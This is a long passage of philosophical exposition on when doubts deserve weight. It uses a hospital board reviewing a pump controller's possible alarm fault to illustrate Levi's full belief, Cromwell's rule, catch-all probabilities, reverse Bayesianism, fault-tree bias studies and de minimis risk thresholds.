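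Full beliefs also include consequences that a person hasn't noticed. In Levi's example, Jones fully believes that Bill is Joe's father and then learns that Joe is married to Sue. This commits him to believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, even if he hasn't worked it out. Similarly, the reviewers might believe both that the software clears its alarm list whenever one alarm interrupts another and that two alarms can interrupt each other. An engineer who put these together would give the board an excellent reason to expect the fault, without any new observation.

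How does something become settled if the evidence doesn't eliminate the alternatives? Levi thinks people may accept some risk of error in return for information. In the rule that Tamminga sets out, an inquirer lists the possible answers to a question and rules out an answer φ if

Q(φ) < q × M(φ).

Here Q(φ) is her credence in φ, and M(φ) is the value of the information she would gain by ruling φ out, scaled so that the values for all the answers add up to 1. The number q, greater than 0 and at most 1, measures how willing she is to risk error to gain information. For the pump there are two answers, fault and no fault. If ruling out either would be equally informative, M is 0.5 for each. The reviewers' credence in the fault is 0.02, so they would rule it out if q were above 0.04.

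Ruling out the fault would drastically affect the reviewers' decision. According to Olsson, Levi held that a person should use the same standard of serious possibility in inquiry and in action. Reviewers who had ruled out the fault would therefore have to give it a probability of zero when deciding on release, and their expected loss would drop from $1 million to nothing. They should plainly be slow to settle this question. Levi allows q to vary with the context, but he also distinguishes the aims of inquiry from practical aims, so it isn't obvious that he could set q based on the $50 million.

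### When Levi would reopen a settled question

A person is certain of what Levi calls their full beliefs, but can later give them up. Tamminga compares them with an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A man says he knows Cascadilla Gorge won't be dry because he saw plenty of water flowing there that morning. His friends walk to the gorge and find it dry, so he has to change his mind, although he had no doubt when he spoke.

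Levi concludes that because a person regards all her full beliefs as true, the wish to avoid error gives her no reason to abandon any of them. On this view, neither "we might be wrong" nor "we have been wrong before" is a reason to reopen a question. Olsson quotes Levi's argument that people can identify past errors only by relying on what they believe now, so they cannot use those errors to cast doubt on all their present beliefs at once. This is a good reply to someone who wants to doubt everything, but it is less convincing against a reviewer who points out that the board has approved three faulty devices in ten years. She is relying on some present beliefs to question one kind of judgment, and the board should listen to her before it treats another approval as settled.

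Levi recognises two reasons for giving up a full belief. One is that the person has run into a contradiction, which can happen when an observation, or a witness or expert they consider reliable, conflicts with what they already believed. Suppose the reviewers fully believe that the controller keeps both alarms, and a trusted technician reports that it has just lost a pair. They cannot keep all their beliefs, because they can't use inconsistent beliefs to separate serious possibilities from the rest. They can stop trusting the technician's method, give up their belief about the controller, or suspend judgment on both. Olsson objected that someone with inconsistent beliefs has no usable standpoint from which to choose among these options. Levi later conceded that the person has to resolve the inconsistency by following a routine instead of deliberating afresh. This is a reason for the board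 to decide in advance how it will respond to a bad test result.

The other reason is to give a rival view a fair hearing. Suppose the reviewers fully believe logins cannot affect the pumps, but pumps on one ward keep restarting at shift changes and nobody can explain why. The colleague's idea about surnames would explain the restarts if two nurses on that ward share a name. As long as the reviewers treat his idea as impossible, they cannot judge it fairly. Levi would have them give up their belief about logins, and as little else as they can, so that both views become serious possibilities. They would then investigate, and might restore the old belief.

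Levi does not give every rival hypothesis a hearing. Giving up a belief means losing information that the person regards as true, so the benefits of the hearing have to outweigh that loss. In Tamminga's account, a hypothesis deserves a hearing if, for example, it explains something that current theories ought to explain and can't. The colleague would therefore get a hearing because of the restarts, not because he said that the pump might freeze.

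### Invented doubts and missing evidence

Without some such requirement, anyone could delay a decision at will. The colleague could go on from nurses with the same surname to nurses with the same birthday, and then to wards on the same floor, taking only a minute to think of each. If each led to a delay costing $200,000, five would cost the hospital $1 million, as much as it expects to lose by releasing the pump with the double alarm unexamined. Invented possibilities can also support any side. A manager who wants an early release can say that the old pumps might all fail next week. If neither speaker needs a reason, the board has no way to choose between them.

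On the other hand, people may have no grounds for a doubt because nobody has looked for any. Olsson retells Peirce's example of the philosopher Auguste Comte, who declared that nobody would ever know what the fixed stars were made of, shortly before scientists invented the spectroscope. An astronomer who had suspected before then that some star contained iron could have offered no observation in support. She would have lacked evidence because of the instruments of the day, whatever the star contained.

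The engineer could be in the same position. If only a two-alarm test could reveal the fault, and the board won't order one until she has evidence of the fault, her doubt can never meet the board's standard. The manufacturer would then do best by testing as little as possible.

Wittgenstein notes that if someone says he doesn't know whether there is a hand in front of him, we might tell him to look closer. He thinks that being able to make sure in this way is essential to how people talk about knowing and doubting. Nobody asks the man to justify his uncertainty before he may look. So the board could ask for much less support for a doubt before ordering an afternoon's test than before delaying the launch. Peirce wanted nobody to block the road of inquiry and saw nothing illogical in trying any theory that comes to mind, though he also advised considering the economics of research. The colleague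 could try his surname test on a spare pump on Saturday without holding up anyone else.

If the controller passed a thorough two-alarm test, the engineer would need to give her colleagues some reason for continuing to doubt it. Until then, each side can fairly ask the other for evidence.

### What counts as a ground

A ground has to connect the possibility to something other than the speaker's imagination. The clearest kind is an observed sign, such as a log that shows two alarms sent and none displayed. Such a log concerns this particular controller, and Peirce thought doubt usually begins with this kind of surprise. A flickering warning light would not be a sign of a lost alarm if it flickered just as often on working controllers. The engineer has not reported any sign of a lost alarm.

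She could instead describe a mechanism. If she knew that the software clears its alarm list whenever one alarm interrupts another, she could explain how two alarms in one second would both vanish. People can easily invent mechanisms too, so it matters whether she knows the software works this way or is guessing. If she is guessing, a programmer can check the code. So far she has said only that the alarms might disappear, not how.

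She does have precedent, in the record of similar controllers. A known rate of failure in similar cases is a ground for doubt, even though it doesn't single this controller out. Austin's "special reason" may seem to require more, since the existence of stuffed birds somewhere is no reason to suspect the one in the garden. But if one in fifty of the birds in local gardens were stuffed, a careful person would want a closer look before staking much on its being a goldfinch. The strength of the ground depends on how similar the cases are. The record is highly relevant if the other controllers ran the same alarm software, and much weaker if they shared only a purpose with this one. Levi's account also requires reviewers to treat the fault as seriously possible if they fully believe that one in fifty such controllers has it and know nothing that sets this one apart.

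A competent person's word can also be a ground for doubt. Levi counts consulting an expert as a routine way of acquiring beliefs, provided that one has reason to consider the expert reliable. But the engineer said only that the controller *might* lose alarms, not that it does. If she has worked on alarm software for years, her remark is some evidence that she has noticed something, even if she can't yet say what, and the board should at least ask her a few questions. If she can then point only to the record, the board should not count her word as a further ground. Her expertise also has limits, just as a nurse who knows the login system well may be a good witness about surnames but a poor one about what happens inside a pump.

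By this count, the engineer has one good ground and possibly some support from her own experience. That is enough to stop the board from dismissing her point as a bare possibility. The surname fault has no ground yet, though the unexplained restarts would provide one.

### When "no evidence" is an excuse

People can misuse the demand for grounds without saying anything false. "There is no evidence that the controller loses alarms" is true of its test file, and would still be true if the controller lost every pair it received. The quickest way to detect the misuse is to ask what the speaker examined and whether it could have shown the fault. A reviewer who relied on a proper test can name it, but others will often repeat that nothing has come up.

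A request for evidence is also suspicious if the person making it opposes the test that could provide the evidence, or keeps raising the standard. When the engineer cites the record, the person asking wants a sign from this controller. When a technician reports a lost alarm, the same person calls it a one-off and asks for a second case. By then the request is no longer sincere, because he would not accept any reason to doubt.

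Sincere people can do this as well. Olsson takes an example from one of Levi's books. Before the invasion of Iraq, President Bush and his closest advisers presumably had no doubt that Saddam Hussein possessed weapons of mass destruction, so they saw no point in letting the weapons inspectors continue. On Peirce's and Levi's view, they did not have to justify that belief to themselves. Olsson adds that they arguably had to justify it to the public and the United Nations, and argues that Levi was too quick to dismiss questions about how people acquired their beliefs. Similarly, a reviewer who is certain that the controller keeps both alarms may see no point in a test, but the patients on the pump could still reasonably ask what she examined before she became certain.

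## How to give a raised possibility a probability

On the Bayesian view, that reviewer should never have become certain. She should give the fault some credence, however small, and revise that credence as evidence comes in. Every raised possibility then gets some credence, so the board doesn't have to rule on whether the engineer's doubt, or her colleague's, is good enough to count. The hard part is deciding how much credence to give each one.

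### Why a credence of zero never recovers

Suppose F is the fault and E is a test result. By Bayes' rule, a reviewer who learns E should move to this credence in F:

P(F | E) = P(E | F) × P(F) / [P(E | F) × P(F) + P(E | not F) × P(not F)]

P(F) is her credence in the fault before the result, which Bayesians call her prior. P(E | F) is how probable she thinks the result would be if the controller had the fault. The numerator is her credence that the fault and the result occur together, and the denominator is her total credence in the result. If P(F) is 0, the numerator is 0 whatever the test result, so her new credence is also 0.

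Cook (2008), in *Musicians, drunks, and Oliver Cromwell*, compares a musician who identifies composers with a drunk who predicts coin tosses. Each is right ten times out of ten. A Bayesian who began with more confidence in the musician will become more confident in both but still trust the musician more. But someone who began by thinking it impossible for a drunk to predict coin tosses will give his claim no credence however many times he succeeds. Similarly, a reviewer who gave this fault a probability of zero could watch the controller lose a hundred pairs of alarms and still have to blame the test rig.

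Cromwell's rule, as Rasmusen (2009) states it, is to avoid priors of 0 and 1 except for statements that are logically true or false, such as 2 + 2 = 4. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who wrote to the synod of the Church of Scotland in August 1650 and begged its members to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". According to Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule*, they were completely certain that Charles II should be king. In Lindley's example, a man who gives a probability of 0 to the moon being made of green cheese would not be convinced even if armies of astronauts came back carrying it.

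Philosophers call a close relative of the rule regularity. Hájek's *Staying Regular?* states it as "If X is possible, then the probability of X is positive". One argument for regularity is that evidence ought to be able to confirm a theory such as relativity, but cannot do so for anyone who initially gives the theory zero probability. Pruss (2021) points out that this argument depends on an earlier one, that people should give positive credence to the reports of evidence. The standard definition of conditional probability divides by the credence in the evidence, so that credence cannot be zero.

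By Cromwell's rule, the surname fault gets more than zero even if nobody on the board can imagine how it would happen.

### Objections to Cromwell's rule

Levi's endless run of tails is possible but has a probability of zero, so it looks like a counterexample to regularity. Some philosophers have tried to save regularity by giving such cases an infinitesimal probability, one that is positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. A simple argument against this starts with a fair coin tossed for ever. Let x be the probability that every toss lands heads. The first toss must land heads, which has a probability of ½, and so must all the later ones. But the later tosses form an endless series of fair tosses too, so the probability that they all land heads should also be x. Then x = x/2, which is true only if x is 0. Defenders of infinitesimals deny that all heads must have the same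 probability in both series. Easwaran, in *Regularity and hyperreal credences*, argues that the popular case for such numbers rests on two mistakes.

These difficulties need not affect the hospital, because its list of possible faults is finite. In *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, Pruss (2021) observes that endless coin tosses do not come up in scientific practice. He argues that scientists can handle the zero-probability cases that do come up by choosing probabilities that preserve "enough" regularity.

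A second objection is that the standard Bayesian rule for learning sets some credences to zero. If a reviewer uses it to learn that the log was clean, her credence that she misread the log falls to 0, and the rule can never raise it again. A strict follower of Cromwell's rule would have to use the version of Bayesian learning that Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1965, which lets her raise her credence in a clean log to, say, 0.999 and adjust her other credences to match.

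Levi would object that Bayes' rule is not the only way to change one's mind. His inquirers give their full beliefs a credence of 1, and when they run into a contradiction they give one up. A zero that Bayes' rule can't raise is a disaster only for someone who has no such procedure. Steele and Stefánsson leave open how a person should revise her credences on learning something to which she had given a probability of zero. Levi's objection is a fair answer to Lindley, but his inquirers need a further account of when to reopen a question, while someone who started at one in a million needs only enough evidence.

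Rasmusen raises the worry that people who are sure of nothing might be troubled by constantly having to do serious Bayesian calculations. A board with a colleague who keeps thinking of new possibilities has reason to share this worry. Cromwell's rule has little effect on the burden, since probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a trillion both satisfy it. Whether the board may then leave the smallest probabilities out of its calculations is a separate question.

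### What a clean test shows

Bayes' rule is most useful to the reviewers when they have a test result to interpret. Let p be their credence in the fault before the test, and let d be the probability that the test would reveal the fault if the controller had it. A faulty controller passes with probability 1 − d. Assume the test gives no false alarms, so that a sound controller always passes. Substituting these into Bayes' rule gives

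credence in the fault after a clean result = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

At 2%, 20 of 1,000 controllers like the hospital's have the fault and 980 do not. If d is 0.9, the test catches 18 of the 20 and misses 2, so 2 of the 982 controllers that pass are faulty.

| Probability that the test would reveal the fault (d) | Faulty controllers that pass | All controllers that pass | Credence after a clean result |
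|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 982 | about 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 14 | 994 | about 1.4% |
| 0 | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |

The last row describes a test that never sends two alarms in the same second. Even if its log had thousands of clean lines, the reviewers' credence should stay at 2%, because a faulty controller would have produced the same log. If d were exactly 1, a clean log would lower their credence to 0 and rule out the fault.

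The arithmetic is even easier with odds. The reviewers start at odds of 1 to 49, and a clean result multiplies these by 1 − d. To reach one in a million, they would need a test that missed no more than about one faulty controller in 20,000, and few tests are that good.

How much the number of trials affects d depends on how often the fault occurs. If a faulty controller loses every pair of alarms, one pair is enough to expose it. If it loses only one pair in 10,000, at random, a test of 10,000 pairs has a 37% chance of missing the fault. If that test found no losses, the reviewers would put the probability of the fault at about 0.7%. Repeating a test helps only if a later run could catch what the first missed, so ten runs on a rig that spaces its alarms a second apart are no more useful than one.

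The rig might also have been broken, so that it would have printed a clean log whatever happened. *Cromwell's principle idealized under the theory of large deviations* applies Cromwell's rule to a statistician's own assumptions. These should also get a credence below 1, because diagnostic checks often show that a model needs revising, and a statistician who had been certain of the model could not revise it by Bayes' theorem. If the reviewers think there is a one-in-twenty chance that the rig was broken, their credence after a clean result with d at 0.9 is about 0.3% instead of 0.2%.

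False alarms barely change the chance of a fault after a clean result, but they greatly reduce it after a bad one. If the same test also flagged 5% of sound controllers, a controller that passed would still have about a 0.2% chance of being faulty. A flagged controller would have only a 27% chance, because the test would flag 49 sound controllers out of the thousand along with the 18 faulty ones.

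### A reserve for what nobody has thought of

All of these figures start from 2%, which the reviewers took from the record of similar controllers. The surname fault has no such record. Worse, the reviewers had given it no credence before the colleague raised it, and Bayes' rule applies only to possibilities that already have some. If they had already divided 100% among the outcomes they knew about, there would be nothing left for this fault.

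One solution is to reserve some probability from the start for a catch-all hypothesis, which is that the truth is something not yet on the list. When someone names a new possibility, its probability comes out of the catch-all, and the other probabilities can stay the same. Steele and Stefánsson describe several versions of this idea. In Patrick Maher's version, each theory that scientists have yet to formulate gets its own placeholder with a non-zero probability.

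The hospital could base its reserve on experience. Suppose three of the 200 devices it approved in the past later failed in a way nobody had listed at the review. The reviewers might then reserve about 1.5% for an unlisted fault in this one. If they think people could have named a thousand faults as plausible as the colleague's, each fault would get about 0.0015%. Multiplied by $50 million, that adds $750 to the expected loss from release. All such faults share the same 1.5%, so the colleague can't raise the total by naming more of them, unless what he says contains evidence.

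Such rates exist even where nobody can name the cause. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein noted in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980) that about 1 in 300 new dams fails when its reservoir is first filled, although engineers typically did not calculate a failure probability for new dams.

Many philosophers think catch-alls are defective. One difficulty is that Bayes' rule requires a probability for the evidence on each hypothesis, and it is hard to say how probable a clean log would be if the controller had a fault nobody has described. For the double alarm, d might be 0.9, but the reviewers have no idea what d is for "something else". They can reasonably keep the 1.5% unchanged after a two-alarm test, though a year of trouble-free use on other wards ought to lower it somewhat.

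de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that the case against catch-alls fails and that orthodox Bayesianism needs no amendment. On her view, people who become aware of something new get better at telling possibilities apart. The reviewers would already have had a credence in "some other fault", and the colleague has taught them to distinguish one case within it.

### Whether old possibilities must give way in proportion

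Others have looked for a rule that does without a reserve. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed what they called reverse Bayesianism. When a person becomes aware of new possibilities, the ratios between her credences in the old ones should stay the same. If P is her credence before and P⁺ her credence afterwards, then for any two old possibilities A and B,

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

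The philosopher Richard Bradley endorses a general form of this rule. *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani 2020) explains it with Bradley's example of tomorrow's weather. Suppose you give 0.4 to cold rain and 0.1 to cold snow, and then realise that it might be misty instead. If you now give mist 0.1, your other probabilities shrink by a tenth, so rain falls to 0.36 and snow to 0.09. Rain is still four times as likely as snow. This is an expansion, because mist excludes the outcomes already on your list. In a refinement, you notice a distinction within an outcome already listed. If it occurs to you that a cold, cloudy day could be humid or dry, you should divide the probability you gave such a day between the two, without changing the total.

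The rule does not fully determine the new probabilities, as *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) points out. It leaves open how much probability the new possibility gets, which is the most important thing missing for a board that wants a number for the surname fault. Karni and Vierø, with a co-author, have since loosened the rule in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2020), which lets a discovery reduce the probability of some old possibilities to zero.

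Steele and Stefánsson think the rule fails whenever a new possibility bears on the comparison between old ones. You see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and you become convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. You should now think an affair less likely relative to a warm friendship, although you have only been told of a possibility. The same can happen with a refinement. A filmgoer wondering whether tonight's film is a thriller or a comedy realises that its language might be easy or hard. She expects easy language because she thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded, and she associates easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely than before.

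They therefore restrict the rule to cases where the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison. Mahtani argues that even this restricted rule goes wrong, relying on two examples with the same structure.

In the first example, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear singing from the shower. You give a probability of 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob, who as far as you know is the only tenant. Then it strikes you that there might be another tenant. If you give 0.2 to that person being the singer, it seems right to lower the landlord and Bob to 0.4 each. Your credence that the singer is a tenant then rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

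In the second case, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to the lion. Then you discover that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. If you give Stonehenge 0.2 and follow the same pattern, heads and the lion both fall to 0.4, which gives a fair coin a 60% chance of landing tails. Heads should stay at 0.5, and only the lion's probability should fall. So the restricted rule, which gave the right answer for the shower, fails for the coin. Because the two cases have the same form, Mahtani doubts that any formal restriction could separate them.

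She thinks the difference comes from attitudes people already had without being conscious of them. Someone on a first visit to what looks like communal accommodation would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant. A close friend who had often stayed in the same small flat would be astonished. Neither had thought of another tenant, so they must have differed in some other way beforehand to react so differently. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, draws another lesson from her cases. He argues that a person first works out how the new possibility fits among the old ones and only then extends her credences to it. A rule like reverse Bayesianism can apply only to the second stage.

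A newly considered possibility therefore need not reduce the probabilities of the old ones proportionally. Proportional reduction is a sensible default when the new possibility excludes the old ones and doesn't affect their relative probabilities. But the pump's controller could both lose double alarms and freeze at certain logins, so considering the surname fault doesn't lower the engineer's 2%. The reviewers may have to lower their credence that the controller has no fault at all, but only if they had not already allowed for unlisted faults.

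Mahtani's account also suggests a way to get a starting number. The chair could ask each reviewer how surprised she would have been, the day before the meeting, to read that the controller freezes when two nurses share a surname, or what odds she would have wanted on a bet that it does. What brought the possibility to mind also matters. In Mahtani's example, the tone of the singing might make you think of another tenant, and the tone is then evidence as well as a reminder. Unexplained restarts would play the same role for the surname fault. If no such evidence prompted the colleague's remark, it only draws the reviewers' attention to a possibility about which they already had a vague opinion.

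People can also foresee that they will hear of new possibilities. In *Higher seminar in the philosophy of science*, a talk on joint work with Steele, Stefánsson argues that rationality hardly constrains how people respond when this happens, but puts surprisingly strict constraints on how they may expect to respond. It would be odd, for instance, for a reviewer to be 98% confident today while fully expecting to be 96% confident after next week's discussion. That is a reason to reserve some probability for possibilities no one has raised yet.

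### How much people leave for "all other problems"

Left to themselves, people seem to reserve too little probability for unlisted possibilities. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied this in *Fault Trees* (1978), using a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. Engineers use such diagrams, called fault trees, to sort the ways a system can fail into branches. The full version had six branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The researchers asked students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start and to say how many delays were due to each branch.

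Some students saw a tree with three of the branches missing. If they had fully allowed for what was missing, they would have moved those branches' share to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* gives the figures:

| Who judged, and what they saw | Share given to "all other problems" | Share if they had allowed for the missing branches |
|---|---|---|
| 93 students, full tree | 7.8% | |
| 29 students, no starting, ignition or mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
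| 26 students, no battery, fuel or engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. But compared with 13 mechanics who saw the full tree, they moved about 40% of the missing share to "all other problems", while students who saw the same shortened tree moved about 16%. Expertise apparently helped, though the groups were too small for the exact difference to be reliable.

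The rest of the missing share went to the branches the students could see. The battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%, the fuel system's from 19.3% to 30.9% and the engine's from 7.6% to 11.6%. Each rose by between 53% and 64%, so the ratios among the three hardly changed. In that respect the students roughly followed reverse Bayesianism, but their estimates were still far off because they had put too little in the reserve. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought it less likely that a car would fail to start at all.

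The students may have trusted whoever drew the diagram to include the main causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation by varying how credible the story behind the diagram was. They also tested whether people find the branch names ambiguous and whether missing causes fail to come to mind. They found that missing causes did fail to come to mind, and that ambiguity added to the error. A hospital board would be prone to the same error, since its members mostly see a list of faults that someone else has prepared.

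### When naming a possibility inflates it

The right-hand column of the table comes from the estimates of people who saw all the branches, not from a count of stalled cars. Seeing the branches may have led them to give some of them too much probability. *Fault Trees* contains some evidence of this. People judged a branch more important in total when it was presented as two separate branches. Listing "lost alarms at the bedside" and "lost alarms at the nurses' station" separately could therefore make the engineer's fault look more probable than a single line would, although the controller is the same.

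Adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects. The experiment therefore gives only weak support to the common assumption that a detailed scenario seems much more probable than a bare one. Judging the detailed scenario more probable would be a mistake, since a vaguer scenario covers more cases.

Slovic and colleagues argue that discussing an unlikely hazard makes it easier to remember and imagine, and so makes it seem riskier whatever the evidence shows. Their main illustration is an anecdote about leading recombinant DNA researchers, who drew public attention to remote risks from newly created organisms and soon regretted it when the speculation grew wilder and people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

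Slovic and colleagues surveyed people about causes of death. At the time, tornadoes killed about 99 Americans a year and lightning about 107, but the people surveyed estimated 564 and 91. Over the months that researchers sampled, an Oregon newspaper reported 36 deaths from tornadoes and one from lightning, and a Massachusetts newspaper reported 25 and none. This fits the idea that people overestimate the probability of memorable dangers. It doesn't prove that the coverage caused the error, since, as Slovic and colleagues acknowledge, newspapers may also print what their readers already find important.

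A board can thus assign too much probability to a fault that an engineer has just described vividly and, at the same meeting, too little to the faults that nobody mentioned. One precaution is to estimate the overall chance of failure from past devices before anyone presents a list of faults, then check that the probabilities of the listed faults, plus a reserve for unlisted ones, add up to roughly that estimate.

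Very small probabilities need particular care. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues report, people chose which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. They were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 90% of the time when they gave odds of a million to 1 or more. A reviewer who feels sure enough to write "one in a million" beside the surname fault may be no more accurate. The 0.0015% is at least based on the hospital's own record of unlisted failures, but the reviewers divided that record by a thousand rival faults, and the thousand was a guess. If they had guessed a hundred, the result would have been ten times as large.

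## Whether a probability can be small enough to ignore

The reviewers have put the probability of the surname fault at 0.0015%, and some of them would rather leave it out than use a figure based on a guess. A de minimis rule would allow this, because it lets people ignore a risk whose probability is below some threshold, even if someone has given good reasons to think the risk is real. The name comes from a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

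People often seem to ignore very small probabilities when deciding what to do. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022), the philosopher Martin Smith imagines finding, while cooking, that he is missing an ingredient. In deciding whether to drive to the shops, he would consider how long it would take and whether they might be closed. He probably wouldn't seriously consider that he might kill someone in an accident on the way, although he knows that he could.

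### Why people want a threshold

One reason to ignore small probabilities is that nobody can think about everything. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, argues that thresholds have no other possible justification, since fully rational policymakers would not need them. He finds it plausible that some thresholds are justified for real policymakers, but says it isn't clear which ones, or even how to find out. A threshold also saves less effort than it seems to, because the reviewers must estimate how probable a fault is before they can apply it, and multiplying that estimate by $50 million takes only a few seconds.

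The other reason comes from a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. In Smith's version, a stranger demands your wallet and says that if you refuse, he will order a nuclear strike that will kill billions of people. You don't believe him, but you can't rule it out. If you give his threat a probability of one in a billion, keeping your wallet means an expected loss of several lives. A lower probability may not help, because the imagined disaster can always be worse. *Tiny probabilities of great value* calls the view behind this reasoning "fanaticism". On this view, any chance of a good outcome, however small, can be better than the certainty of another good outcome if the first is good enough. Believing a stranger less the more he threatens or promises solves the problem only if your credence falls at least as fast as the stakes rise.

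In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) concludes from such cases that people should treat very small probabilities as zero when deciding what to do, however much is at stake. One of his reasons is that a person has only one life, and always choosing the highest expected value could make that life very likely to go badly. *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, by the research group Rethink Priorities, compares a certain 990 with a bet that pays 1 million with a probability of 0.001 and otherwise loses 10. The bet is worth 990.01 on average. Someone who could take it millions of times might sensibly prefer it, but someone who can take it only once will almost certainly lose 10.

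Rejecting fanaticism also creates problems. Saving ten billion lives with a probability of 0.999999 seems far better than saving one life for certain. Saving ten billion times as many lives with a probability of 0.999998 seems better again. If every such step is an improvement, a long enough series ends in a bet whose probability is below the threshold but which is better than the earlier bets above the threshold. So a defender of thresholds must either say that some step is not an improvement, however much the prize grows, or deny that a series of improvements always ends in something better. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call a theory "timid" if it implies that some such step is not an improvement and "reckless" if it implies that every step is, and they find problems with both.

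Even if Monton is right, his rule won't help the hospital. He sets his own threshold by asking what he would pay to play a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. The game has an infinite expected payout, but he would pay only $50, which puts his threshold at about one in two quadrillion. The surname fault is about thirty billion times as probable as that. The reviewers don't need a threshold to keep this fault in proportion, because it adds only $750 to the expected loss from release. They can take it into account and still refuse to spend more than that looking for it.

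### Ways of applying a threshold

Suppose the board nevertheless decides to ignore anything less probable than 1 in 1,000. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, compares several ways of doing this, and the differences matter. In the simplest, which she calls naive discounting, the reviewers keep their real credence in the surname fault but calculate as if it were zero. Smith gives a formula for this. If φ is the claim that no outcome below the threshold will happen, the value of an action A is

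Σ P(O | A and φ) × u(O)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O, and u(O) is how good or bad each would be. The reviewers cross out the surname fault and scale up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1.

They could also delete the fault from their list before they start. The arithmetic would be the same, but Smith thinks it is better to ignore a risk openly, as a step in the decision, than to leave it out of the description of the problem. If the board later lowers its threshold or hears of unexplained restarts, it can't tell from the shortened list what it had left out. If the fault stayed on the list, marked "0.0015%, below threshold", the next reviewer could see why it was ignored and disagree.

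A third method trims only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) proposes one version. The board would rank the outcomes from worst to best and find the points beyond which no more than half the threshold probability lies, here 0.05% at each end. It would then give any outcome beyond either point the value at that point. Suppose the surname fault would cost $5 billion. Because the double alarm has a 2% chance of costing $50 million, the board would count the surname fault as a $50 million loss too, but would keep its probability of 0.0015%. Trimming therefore limits how much an extreme outcome can affect the decision, without treating the outcome as impossible.

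### Splitting a risk into small enough parts

The double alarm's probability of 2% is twenty times the board's threshold of 1 in 1,000, but the board could still end up ignoring it if the engineer divides it into smaller possibilities. Suppose the engineer lists 40 equally likely places in the code where the fault could be, and the controller has the fault in at most one of them. Each of the 40 variants has a probability of 0.05%, which is below the threshold. If the board considers them one at a time, it may ignore them all. The expected loss from release then falls from $1 million to nothing, although the engineer has only described the fault more carefully. Without a threshold, each variant contributes $25,000 and the total is still $1 million.

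In Smith's example, he wants to drill a hole in his wall to hang a picture, and one in 10,000 houses like his has asbestos in its walls. Half of those houses have blue asbestos and half have brown, so the probability of each type is 1 in 20,000. If he may ignore any probability below 1 in 15,000, he must consider asbestos but may ignore both blue asbestos and brown asbestos. Describing everything in as much detail as possible doesn't help, because then every outcome is improbable, including the harmless ones. Pruss makes the same point with a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. The game is obviously worth playing, but each result is so improbable that a player who ignored improbable results would have nothing left to consider.

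Grouping together all the variants that would do the same harm doesn't always solve the problem. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) describes two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who have an absolute duty not to kill civilians but may ignore risks below 0.3%. Each wants to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of going astray. Boris's missile would then hit a building with 100 people in it, so he must not test it. Doris's would hit one of two buildings, with 99 people in one and 101 in the other. Because these outcomes differ in harm, they aren't grouped together. Each has a probability of 0.2%, so Doris may ignore both and go ahead.

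One could lower the threshold as the number of outcomes grows. Barrington replies with a third commander, Morris, who may test his missile because it has slightly less than a 0.3% chance of going astray. Suppose someone then offers Morris one of many different prizes if the test goes well. Each successful outcome becomes too improbable to count. If Morris lowers the threshold enough to count these outcomes, he must also count the risk of killing civilians, so the offer of a prize makes the test impermissible.

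Trimming the extremes works much better. If the 40 variants of the double alarm would cost slightly different amounts, averaging $50 million, Pruss's method lets the board replace the cost of the worst variant with that of the next worst. The expected loss stays at about $1 million. But if the double alarm had a total probability of less than 0.05% and nothing else could go wrong, trimming would replace its cost with zero, so the board still has to defend its threshold.

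### What people would have to ignore

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, review proposals for where to set the threshold, including using a fixed number, ignoring risks no greater than those found in nature, and ignoring risks whose effects nobody could detect afterwards. A fixed number is arbitrary, and some natural risks, such as radon gas, are serious. Whether an effect can be detected depends on how high the risk already was. A substance that adds half a percentage point to people's risk of death is equally dangerous whether that risk was otherwise close to zero or already 10%, but investigators can identify its victims in the first case and can't distinguish its effect from random variation in the second.

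Lundgren and Stefánsson think any sensible threshold would depend on the context, including how many people are at risk, which leads to their main objection. Suppose a chemical gives everyone exposed to it a one-in-a-million chance of dying, and towns of 1,000 people decide separately whether to allow it. In each town, the chance that anyone dies is just under 1 in 1,000, so under the board's threshold each town may ignore it. If 10,000 towns do so, about ten people will die, and it is almost certain that at least one will. Lundgren and Stefánsson assume that nobody may ignore a sure death. To avoid this result, a regulator would have to apply the threshold to the whole population over time, allowing for every other chemical that people might later introduce. No ordinary regulator can do that, and a regulator who could would have little need for a rule meant to save effort.

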